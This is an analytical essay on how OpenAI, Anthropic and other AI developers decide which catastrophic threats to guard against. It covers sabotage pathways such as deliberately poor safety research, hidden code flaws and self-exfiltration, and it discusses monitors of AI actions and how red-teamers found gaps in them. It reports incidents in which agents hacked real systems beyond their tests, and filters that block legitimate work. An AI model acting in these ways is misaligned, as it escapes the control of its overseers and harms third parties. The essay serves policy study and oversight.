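A Research Category can still affect the safeguards. For example, if a model is also highly capable in a Tracked Category, OpenAI may require safeguards that withstand the model's attempts to undermine them. But the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only category that firmly requires safeguards against misalignment, and it expresses concern about where OpenAI set the cybersecurity threshold. A model might be able to corrupt safety research without being an exceptional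 hacker, in which case it wouldn't trigger those safeguards.

### Scenarios that people can simulate

OpenAI says that Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, partly inspired its own criteria. Meta also asked for a causal pathway, but its test for "plausible" was stricter, because its staff had to be able to define at least one threat scenario along the pathway that they could simulate.

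If nobody can simulate any part of a threat, it fails Meta's test of plausibility, whereas OpenAI can call it plausible but not yet measurable and put it in a Research Category. OpenAI's wording is more accurate, because a lack of laboratory methods is not evidence of whether a harm can happen. Meta's test has the practical advantage that testers can work on every threat on the list.

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and works out what a model would need to be able to do to make each one possible. It calls the results critical capability levels. In April 2026 it also introduced tracked capability levels. Like OpenAI's thresholds, these levels describe the model's capabilities, so a developer can apply them without knowing how many attackers exist.

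### Likelihood as an entry criterion at Anthropic

Anthropic considers likelihood when it first chooses which threat models to prioritise, according to an appendix to its *Risk Report* (February 2026). It looks for threats that could do great damage and are likely to do it, and where AI clearly adds to what other technologies already make possible. It gives lower priority to attacks that have historically been rare or less damaging, unless it has a specific reason to expect AI to change that pattern. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether a threat would arrive with little warning.

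Anthropic's approach resembles the case for credible probabilities, but its standard of evidence is much lower. According to a footnote, Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of expected loss and sometimes reasons informally about which threats would score highest. That makes it closer to the Bayesians, although it doesn't publish a probability for each threat that others could check.

Its reasoning about sabotage includes a neat piece of arithmetic. Let p be the probability of a global catastrophe and D the damage it would do. Anthropic concentrates on sabotage that would raise p by about half. The extra expected damage is then

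0.5 × p × D

which is half of the original expected damage, p × D, whatever the value of p. Anthropic can conclude that such sabotage would be nearly as serious as the catastrophe it makes more likely, without knowing how likely the catastrophe is.

The calculation leaves out the chance that a model commits the sabotage at all. If that chance is q, the extra expected damage is

q × 0.5 × p × D

With q at one in 100, sabotage adds only half a percent to the expected damage. Anthropic gives no figure for q, but it would consider this kind of harm very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything they did. It would consider the harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior engineers with very little oversight. Anthropic uses "plausible" here for a degree of likelihood, while OpenAI uses it to mean that someone can trace a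 causal pathway, which isn't a matter of degree in the same sense.

No AI system has caused a catastrophe by corrupting research, so the historical check could easily have excluded sabotage. Anthropic can still include sabotage under its exception for cases where AI changes the pattern. The exception is sensible, but almost any new AI threat could qualify for it, so the check mostly affects threats that resemble familiar crimes.

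These criteria produced four threat models: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. Anthropic studies many other dangers but argues that focusing its main safety policy on a few will produce better safeguards. The four do not include cyberattacks, although OpenAI tracks them. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most extreme outcomes, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and ordinary hacking may not be that severe.

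The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understands this argument but thinks that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with cyber risks, and finds their absence from the core threat models odd. A threat that a developer leaves off its list can still be a step in one that it includes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the security blog rud.is, offensive hacking had no chapter in Anthropic's report but drove more of its changes than anything else. It affected the assessment of misalignment, the monitoring of models inside the company and the rules on keeping customers' data.

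### Where Anthropic uses "plausible" as a trigger

Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets a lower bar for sabotage than you would expect from the company's priorities. In version 3.4, which took effect in July, the threshold for misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. It must be plausible that such a system could carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, but nobody has to show that the system is inclined to do so.

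Once a system crosses this threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that the sabotage won't happen. If the risk is "merely plausible", the argument can be fairly simple and rely on what the system can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need more, such as monitoring, restrictions on access and evidence that the system isn't inclined to deceive people.

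The policy uses "plausible" differently in its threshold for automated research. A developer can cross that threshold in two ways. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress could double, so that two years' progress happens in one. If a model's effective resources normally grow ninefold in a year, they would then grow about 81-fold (9 × 9). The doubling counts only if automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

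In this threshold, the plausibility standard applies to the cause of something Anthropic can observe or forecast. That cause would be hard to prove, because a company that automates its research may also be hiring people and buying more computers. If Anthropic required proof, it could pass the threshold and still argue for months about the cause. Requiring only a plausible link makes such a delay harder.

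Anthropic has also changed what counts as a threat. In February its account of sabotage included innocent mistakes by models in high-stakes work. According to thezvi, the August version leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes. He objects that recent failures at OpenAI did mostly incidental harm, including accidental damage to the training process. An error in a model's safety research could mislead someone who relies on it as badly as a lie could. In May Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological weapons to cover models that can replace scarce human experts. thezvi considers that a reasonable main scenario but worries about examining only one path.

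### Eight ways to commit sabotage

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* combines a list of plausible paths to harm with an expected-loss calculation. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains the method. Anthropic names eight pathways by which a model could cause harm, such as deliberately doing poor safety research, hiding flaws in code for a future model to use, and copying itself out of the company. It divides the total risk into harm through these pathways, harm through any others, and harm from misalignment that someone created deliberately.

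For the eight pathways, it considers misalignment that it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. The expected harm from each is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

Anthropic fills in most of the formula's terms with words such as "low" and "very low". The formula still helps because a critic can identify which term they dispute. But these verbal ratings don't show how small the product is, and thezvi calls this part of the analysis an accounting identity that is true but may not be useful.

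Pathways that aren't on the list pose a harder problem. Anthropic argues that its threat modelling is sufficient. The LessWrong post criticises this argument as unsatisfying, summarising it as the company having tried its best to think of pathways. thezvi objects more specifically that if a team names eight dangers and builds defences against them, its success doesn't reliably show how it would cope with a ninth. The team would learn more by choosing the defences first and testing them against dangers that someone else had listed independently. Developers could do this without knowing how likely any of the dangers were.

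### Which attacks the testers try

Once a threat is on the list, OpenAI has to decide which deployments to test for it. It tests any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless an earlier report on safeguards already deals with the risk. This covers every frontier model it plans to release and important changes to older ones, such as publishing a model's weights. It also covers agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance. The rules don't require anyone to calculate the chance, and the same group of senior staff decides unclear cases.

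During the tests, OpenAI tries to match the strongest attacker in its threat model. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best supporting software available. If OpenAI planned to release the weights, testers might also train the model further, as an attacker could. The company treats the capability it measures as a minimum, because someone may find a better method after the release.

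Anthropic's most visible red-team effort has concentrated on biological and chemical weapons. The company pays outsiders who find ways round the filters that block dangerous requests. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, of finding such weaknesses at least as well as all those outsiders combined. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounty programmes that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete in October. When setting the goal, it acknowledged that it might one day face attackers more sophisticated than its existing methods could simulate. Matching several hundred bounty hunters is a demanding and measurable standard, but a state with a large team might know methods that none of them has tried.

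For sabotage, testers have to imitate a model. Anthropic uses another AI system to watch for harmful actions by the models its staff use. In February it reported that this monitor caught 91 percent of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks. The monitor also caught all 37 of a simpler set that an older Claude model had generated and Britain's AI Security Institute supplied, and all five real records that people had altered to include an attack. But the people who altered those records didn't revise them after seeing what the monitor caught, which real saboteurs might do.

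According to rud.is, someone from METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. High scores against predetermined examples were therefore a poor guide to what a person free to look for gaps could do.

### Leaving out attackers who are too strong

Anthropic excludes some attackers because it can't stop them. It protects its more dangerous models with safeguards called ASL-3, which are meant to prevent misuse and theft. The February report excludes three groups from its scope: state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with similar resources and the skill to invent new attacks, and sophisticated insiders. Defending against nation-states and such insiders would take security investments "beyond what we've currently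 achieved", according to the report. According to rud.is, the August report kept these limits and said that no frontier developer could yet meet the higher standard.

This is a test of feasibility, which is separate from plausibility and probability. A foreign intelligence service could plausibly steal a valuable model, and Anthropic expects the incentive to grow, because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as companies make it harder to misuse or copy their models through normal access. The threat could therefore become more probable while remaining out of scope.

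Anthropic gave a different reason when it widened the exclusion of insiders in May 2025, arguing that protection against them was unnecessary under its threat models. It said the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, more likely through a widely shared way around the filters than through theft. It also argued that employees added little to the risk because few were capable of stealing a model, and that its AI research scenarios mostly involved sabotage by the model, which doesn't require anyone to steal it. New evidence could overturn this argument because it rests on relevance and likelihood, whereas the 2026 explanation would still apply if theft were almost certain.

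Suppose, with invented figures, that ten excluded groups each have a 5 percent chance of stealing a model in a given year, and that their attempts are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or 40 percent

Anthropic could truthfully report that it was well protected against every attacker within its scope, and the model would still have a 40 percent chance of being stolen. A thief with the weights can also remove the model's refusals and run it without the filters that the red team tried to break.

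Infeasibility is a good reason not to spend money on a defence, but it doesn't justify leaving the attacker out of the estimate of residual risk. The same is true of attacks that nuclear guards can't stop. Keeping the threat on the list also prompts a developer to consider other responses, such as asking a government for help, storing fewer copies of the model or delaying the training of one that would be disastrous in the wrong hands.

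The Responsible Scaling Policy lists Anthropic's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry, which go further. It recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers defend against the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by credible safety rules of their own. That would probably require the fourth of RAND's five security levels, as well as controls on insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research and comprehensive monitoring of its AI development. It says it can't commit to the full recommendations alone, because if one company paused while its competitors continued, the least careful developers might set the pace.

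## What developers did when they could not rule a threat out

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day and tightened its security, without first estimating how likely anyone was to use the model in an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic had both made similar decisions in 2025 because they could not rule out dangerous capabilities related to biological weapons.

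### Astra

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it has either of two abilities. The first is finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-defended systems without human help. The second is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI can show that a model meets the threshold by demonstrating either ability, but to rule the threshold out it has to show that the model has neither. This is harder because a model that has an ability may still fail a test if the testers gave it poor tools or too little time.

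OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements. It isolated its testing, strengthened the protection of the model's weights and planned further tests with government agencies and safety organisations. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but withdrew that promise in February 2026.

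Over the next few weeks, OpenAI collected more evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that the model met the threshold.

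OpenAI judged that its new safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model, which it did two days later under the name GPT-6 Astra. When tested with attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to stop the remaining 8.5 percent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at respecting security limits but harder to monitor, so the company knew some risk remained when it released the model.

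If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening security, it would have handled Astra for another 25 days without the added protections, even though the model probably already met its highest threshold. Later tests confirmed what OpenAI suspected Astra could do, but they couldn't show whether anyone would have stolen or misused the model in that time.

Some of the delay came from an earlier incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August. Outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's delay came from the incident and how much from the failure to rule out the threshold.

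### Legitimate work that safeguards stop

OpenAI warned before the release that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work. This could happen even to tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, especially during long agent runs. The company gave no figure for how often it expected this.

An accurate filter can still flag mostly harmless tasks if attacks are rare. Suppose users give a model a million tasks a day and 100 of them are malicious (these figures are invented). A filter that catches 95 percent of the malicious tasks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones would flag 95 malicious tasks and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99 percent of the flagged tasks would be harmless.

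The restrictions can also weaken security. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and defenders were to get wider access later. OpenAI acknowledged that this would prevent some agencies and businesses from using the model to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same objection to training models to refuse requests for this kind of help. The harm depends on how long defenders have to wait and whether attackers can get a comparable model in the meantime.

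Anthropic accepted similar drawbacks that September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, places the model in the lower of the company's two tiers of cyber risk. Anthropic still chose a wide safety margin for Fable, the public version, because the model was getting closer to the higher tier. Fable's filters therefore block some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5's filters did at launch. On most of Anthropic's services, an older model answers the blocked requests, so a user flagged by mistake gets a weaker answer, which is usually better than having the task stopped.

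### Biological safeguards in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. The company was assessing whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background obtain a weapon capable of mass harm. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 could do this, but could not rule it out.

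*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic began putting the ASL-3 safeguards in place when its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't yet need them, because it expected that models released soon might. Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, alongside Opus 4 with only the less demanding ASL-2 safeguards, so users of the weaker model didn't have to put up with filters meant for the stronger one.

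By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. So within 16 months, one of its models had the ability Anthropic had worried about. That supports its decision to have safeguards ready early, but doesn't show that Opus 4 had the ability.

The safeguards had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure that, from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations between its models and the contractors who gave feedback on them. About 50,000 people had this access and produced some 133 million exchanges.

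Anthropic had another of its models search the records, and that model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This accidental experiment in doing without the filters is weak evidence about whether they are needed. If the search missed nothing and none of the 50,000 people misused the model, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 17,000 people like them would. At that rate, a service with 100 million users could still have almost 6,000 people who would misuse it. Contractors doing a job are also a poor sample of people who want a weapon, and one such person might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

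Anthropic did not consider these contractors' platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 report. When the company found the gap, it raised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". A team can respond cautiously to a threat it can't rule out and still leave one means of access unguarded because nobody identified it.

OpenAI also took a precaution in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High for biological and chemical risk, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A month earlier, it had described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High threshold for biology. In August 2025 it gave GPT-5's reasoning model, which was stronger, the same rating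 with the same caveat. This later decision did not settle whether ChatGPT Agent had needed the precaution.

If models keep improving, a developer that adds safeguards too soon has mostly got the timing wrong. If the safeguards cost $5 million a month and the developer introduces them six months before a model needs them, the early start costs $30 million, plus whatever legitimate users lose in those months. The cost is far higher if models never gain the dangerous ability, or if the safeguards turn out to be the wrong ones.

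### From "very low" to "low"

A developer can also raise its estimate of a threat it had nearly ruled out. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview kept the rating at very low, but put the risk higher than for previous models. In August, the company raised the rating to "low".

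The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says Anthropic chose the higher rating because "recent incident disclosures" about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it more uncertain, though it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower one. According to thezvi, models in Anthropic's own tests had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI.

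According to The Next Web, senior people at Anthropic argued for and against the change. Their disagreement is understandable, because it isn't obvious that greater uncertainty should raise a risk rating. The case for raising it rests on the difference between a middle estimate and an average. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale,

average = middle estimate × e^(σ²/2)

where σ measures how wide the uncertainty is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the middle estimate of the annual chance of catastrophe is one in a million, and there is a 5 percent chance that the true figure is more than ten times higher. Then σ is about 1.4 and the average is 2.7 in a million. If some worrying incidents make the team less sure, so that there is now a 5 percent chance that the true figure is more than 100 times higher, σ doubles. The middle estimate is still one in a million,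 but the average rises to about 50 in a million.

A Bayesian would therefore have reason to raise the rating even if the most likely explanation of the evidence hadn't changed. But Anthropic publishes no such distribution, and thezvi doesn't think that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. Readers can't tell whether the August change means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. thezvi would have been inclined to call the risk "medium".

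Anthropic's most concrete tests had also stopped registering improvements in what its models could do. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company's admission that it was "less confident" in its assessment of Model 2, a powerful model that it uses only internally.

### Pathways that nobody has listed

Anthropic's August rating also covers harm outside the eight pathways named in its Risk Report. For these unlisted pathways, the company relies mainly on having a good answer to each danger it identified.

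Those answers are evidence about eight pathways. To extend them to a ninth, Anthropic needs a reason to think that the ninth would be at least as difficult for a model or as easy for people to stop. Its one partial reason is its claim that current models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. If that is true, it helps against any pathway that depends on concealment, including unlisted ones. thezvi agrees that a strong version of the claim would help in many places, but says that even a complete lack of covert ability wouldn't give him much assurance. A model can also do damage without concealing anything, as when one accidentally damaged a training process at OpenAI.

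Anthropic also divided its attention unevenly in its February report, giving about ten pages to the eight pathways and about one to all the others. No team can write at length about dangers it hasn't imagined, but Anthropic called the remaining risk low when it could have said that it didn't know how large the risk was.

thezvi also points out a problem with the arithmetic. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately created misalignment as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. The overall risk therefore has to be at least "low", whatever happened in the cybersecurity tests, and it is hard to see how the company's arguments could have supported "very low".

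A developer could use its record of past incidents to estimate how likely it is to encounter a pathway it hasn't listed. Under a rule devised by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, the chance that the next case will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of cases. If a developer had recorded 40 incidents of misbehaviour and six of them were the only one of their kind, the chance that the next incident would be of a new kind is about 6 ÷ 40, or 15 percent. The rule doesn't estimate how harmful the new kind would be, and it becomes unreliable when a more capable model replaces the ones that produced the record. Still, it would give critics a count they could check instead of a statement of confidence.

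### METR's reviews of automated research

In February, Anthropic also claimed to have nearly ruled out a threat. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low" because it believed Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of its entry-level researchers. METR reviewed that part of the report and agreed with the rating, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to support it.

Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains a flaw in the survey's key question, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if people made modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the chance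 was 1 percent had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 49 percent. Surveying more people wouldn't have solved this, because even a thousand such answers would be compatible with a chance of 49 percent. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any figure.

Five of the 16 employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so. METR originally considered this discrepancy a significant problem with how Anthropic presented the evidence. It expected the company to correct its account, so it dropped that objection and a minor one from the updated review but kept its criticisms of Anthropic's reasoning. One was that contacting only the people with alarming answers could bias the results towards low risk,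 though METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

METR also thought Anthropic was wrong to focus on ruling out the complete automation of research. AI systems might one day do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still choose what to study. Progress could then be dangerously fast even though no model had fully replaced the researchers.

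METR accepted the rating because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in important fields, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it doing so. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. This matters because a developer will apply the same methods to its next model, which may be more dangerous. The review was also not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, but METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information.

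By August, Anthropic had better evidence about whether a model could fully replace its research staff. It had built a test called CoBench, in which a model has to find the causes of engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The company thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. If 85 percent is the right standard and the model was trying, that score is much stronger evidence than a survey. But it doesn't show whether the model could speed up research without fully replacing the staff.

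METR returned to that problem in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic was more definite in the public version, where it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a speedup above two plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If that figure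 is off by up to 5 percent in either direction, the true one is between 1.87 and 2.07.

Anthropic could not rule out that it had crossed its threshold, but it reported that it had not. OpenAI was similarly unsure about Astra and tightened its security. Anthropic's threshold is the less serious of the two, because Anthropic intended it to give warning well before the danger. But mistakenly declaring a threshold crossed does the least harm when the threshold is an early warning, so it is strange to require proof before declaring this one crossed.

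Developers have this freedom wherever a test gives an unclear result. In Anthropic's test of influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range linked to the company's second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people. Those are fair criticisms, but if Anthropic had strictly followed a rule of acting on any threat it couldn't rule out, it would have had to treat the model as if it belonged in that tier.

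A developer can also change what it has to rule out. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons used to cover any model that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. Anthropic then narrowed it to models that could stand in for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may already give such attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but under it Anthropic no longer has to act only because it can't rule out significant help.

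### What each mistake costs

A decision to act on an unexcluded threat still involves a probability, though it is the probability that the model has a certain ability rather than the probability of a catastrophe. Call it q. Let L be the extra loss to expect if a model with that ability goes without stronger safeguards, and C the cost of the safeguards while the developer finds out more. On expected loss, the developer should act if

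q × L > C

Suppose, using invented figures, that a month's delay and the work it blocks cost $200 million, and that L is $2 billion. The developer should then act if q is above 10 percent, so it doesn't have to think the model is probably dangerous. But L depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do, both of which risk models estimate poorly. If L could be anywhere from $400 million to $20 billion, the break-even value of q could range from 50 percent down to 1 percent.

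The consequences also differ in how long they last. OpenAI could resume its paused work on Astra once the new controls were ready, and it can loosen a filter that blocks too much. But it could not recover a model's weights after a thief had copied them. This favours acting early when the precaution is temporary, but less so when restrictions last for years, because blocked research and unrepaired software flaws add up.

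It is also easier to find out about some mistakes than others:

| | The model has the dangerous ability | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer strengthens safeguards | Later tests may confirm the ability, as with Astra | Users notice the delays and blocked work, but nobody may ever show that the safeguards were unnecessary |
| Developer does not | There may be an attack, a near miss or nothing that anyone notices | Nothing happens |

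If a developer clears a model and nothing happens, outsiders can't tell whether the developer was right or lucky. At Anthropic, for example, the gap involving the contractors' conversations lasted eleven months before anyone found it. The company said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

Too few cases have been disclosed to estimate how often developers raise false alarms or miss real threats. OpenAI and Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5's reasoning model and Astra as dangerous before they had proof. Only the suspicion about Astra is known to have been settled later, and it was confirmed. That one confirmation is compatible with almost any rate of false alarms, because even if only 5 percent of such suspicions were correct, the first one checked would have a one-in-20 chance of being confirmed.

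The cases aren't a random sample either. Developers chose which decisions to announce, and they have more reason to publicise caution than a model they cleared by mistake. Outside reviewers can fill in only some of what is missing. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

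Developers could produce better data by checking their old decisions with newer tests. If Anthropic ran its 2026 biology tests on Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, it could find out whether it had been right to put stronger safeguards on one and not the other. OpenAI could do the same with ChatGPT Agent and the models it rated below High. Developers would need to decide in advance which models to retest, and to publish every result, including any that showed they had been wrong.
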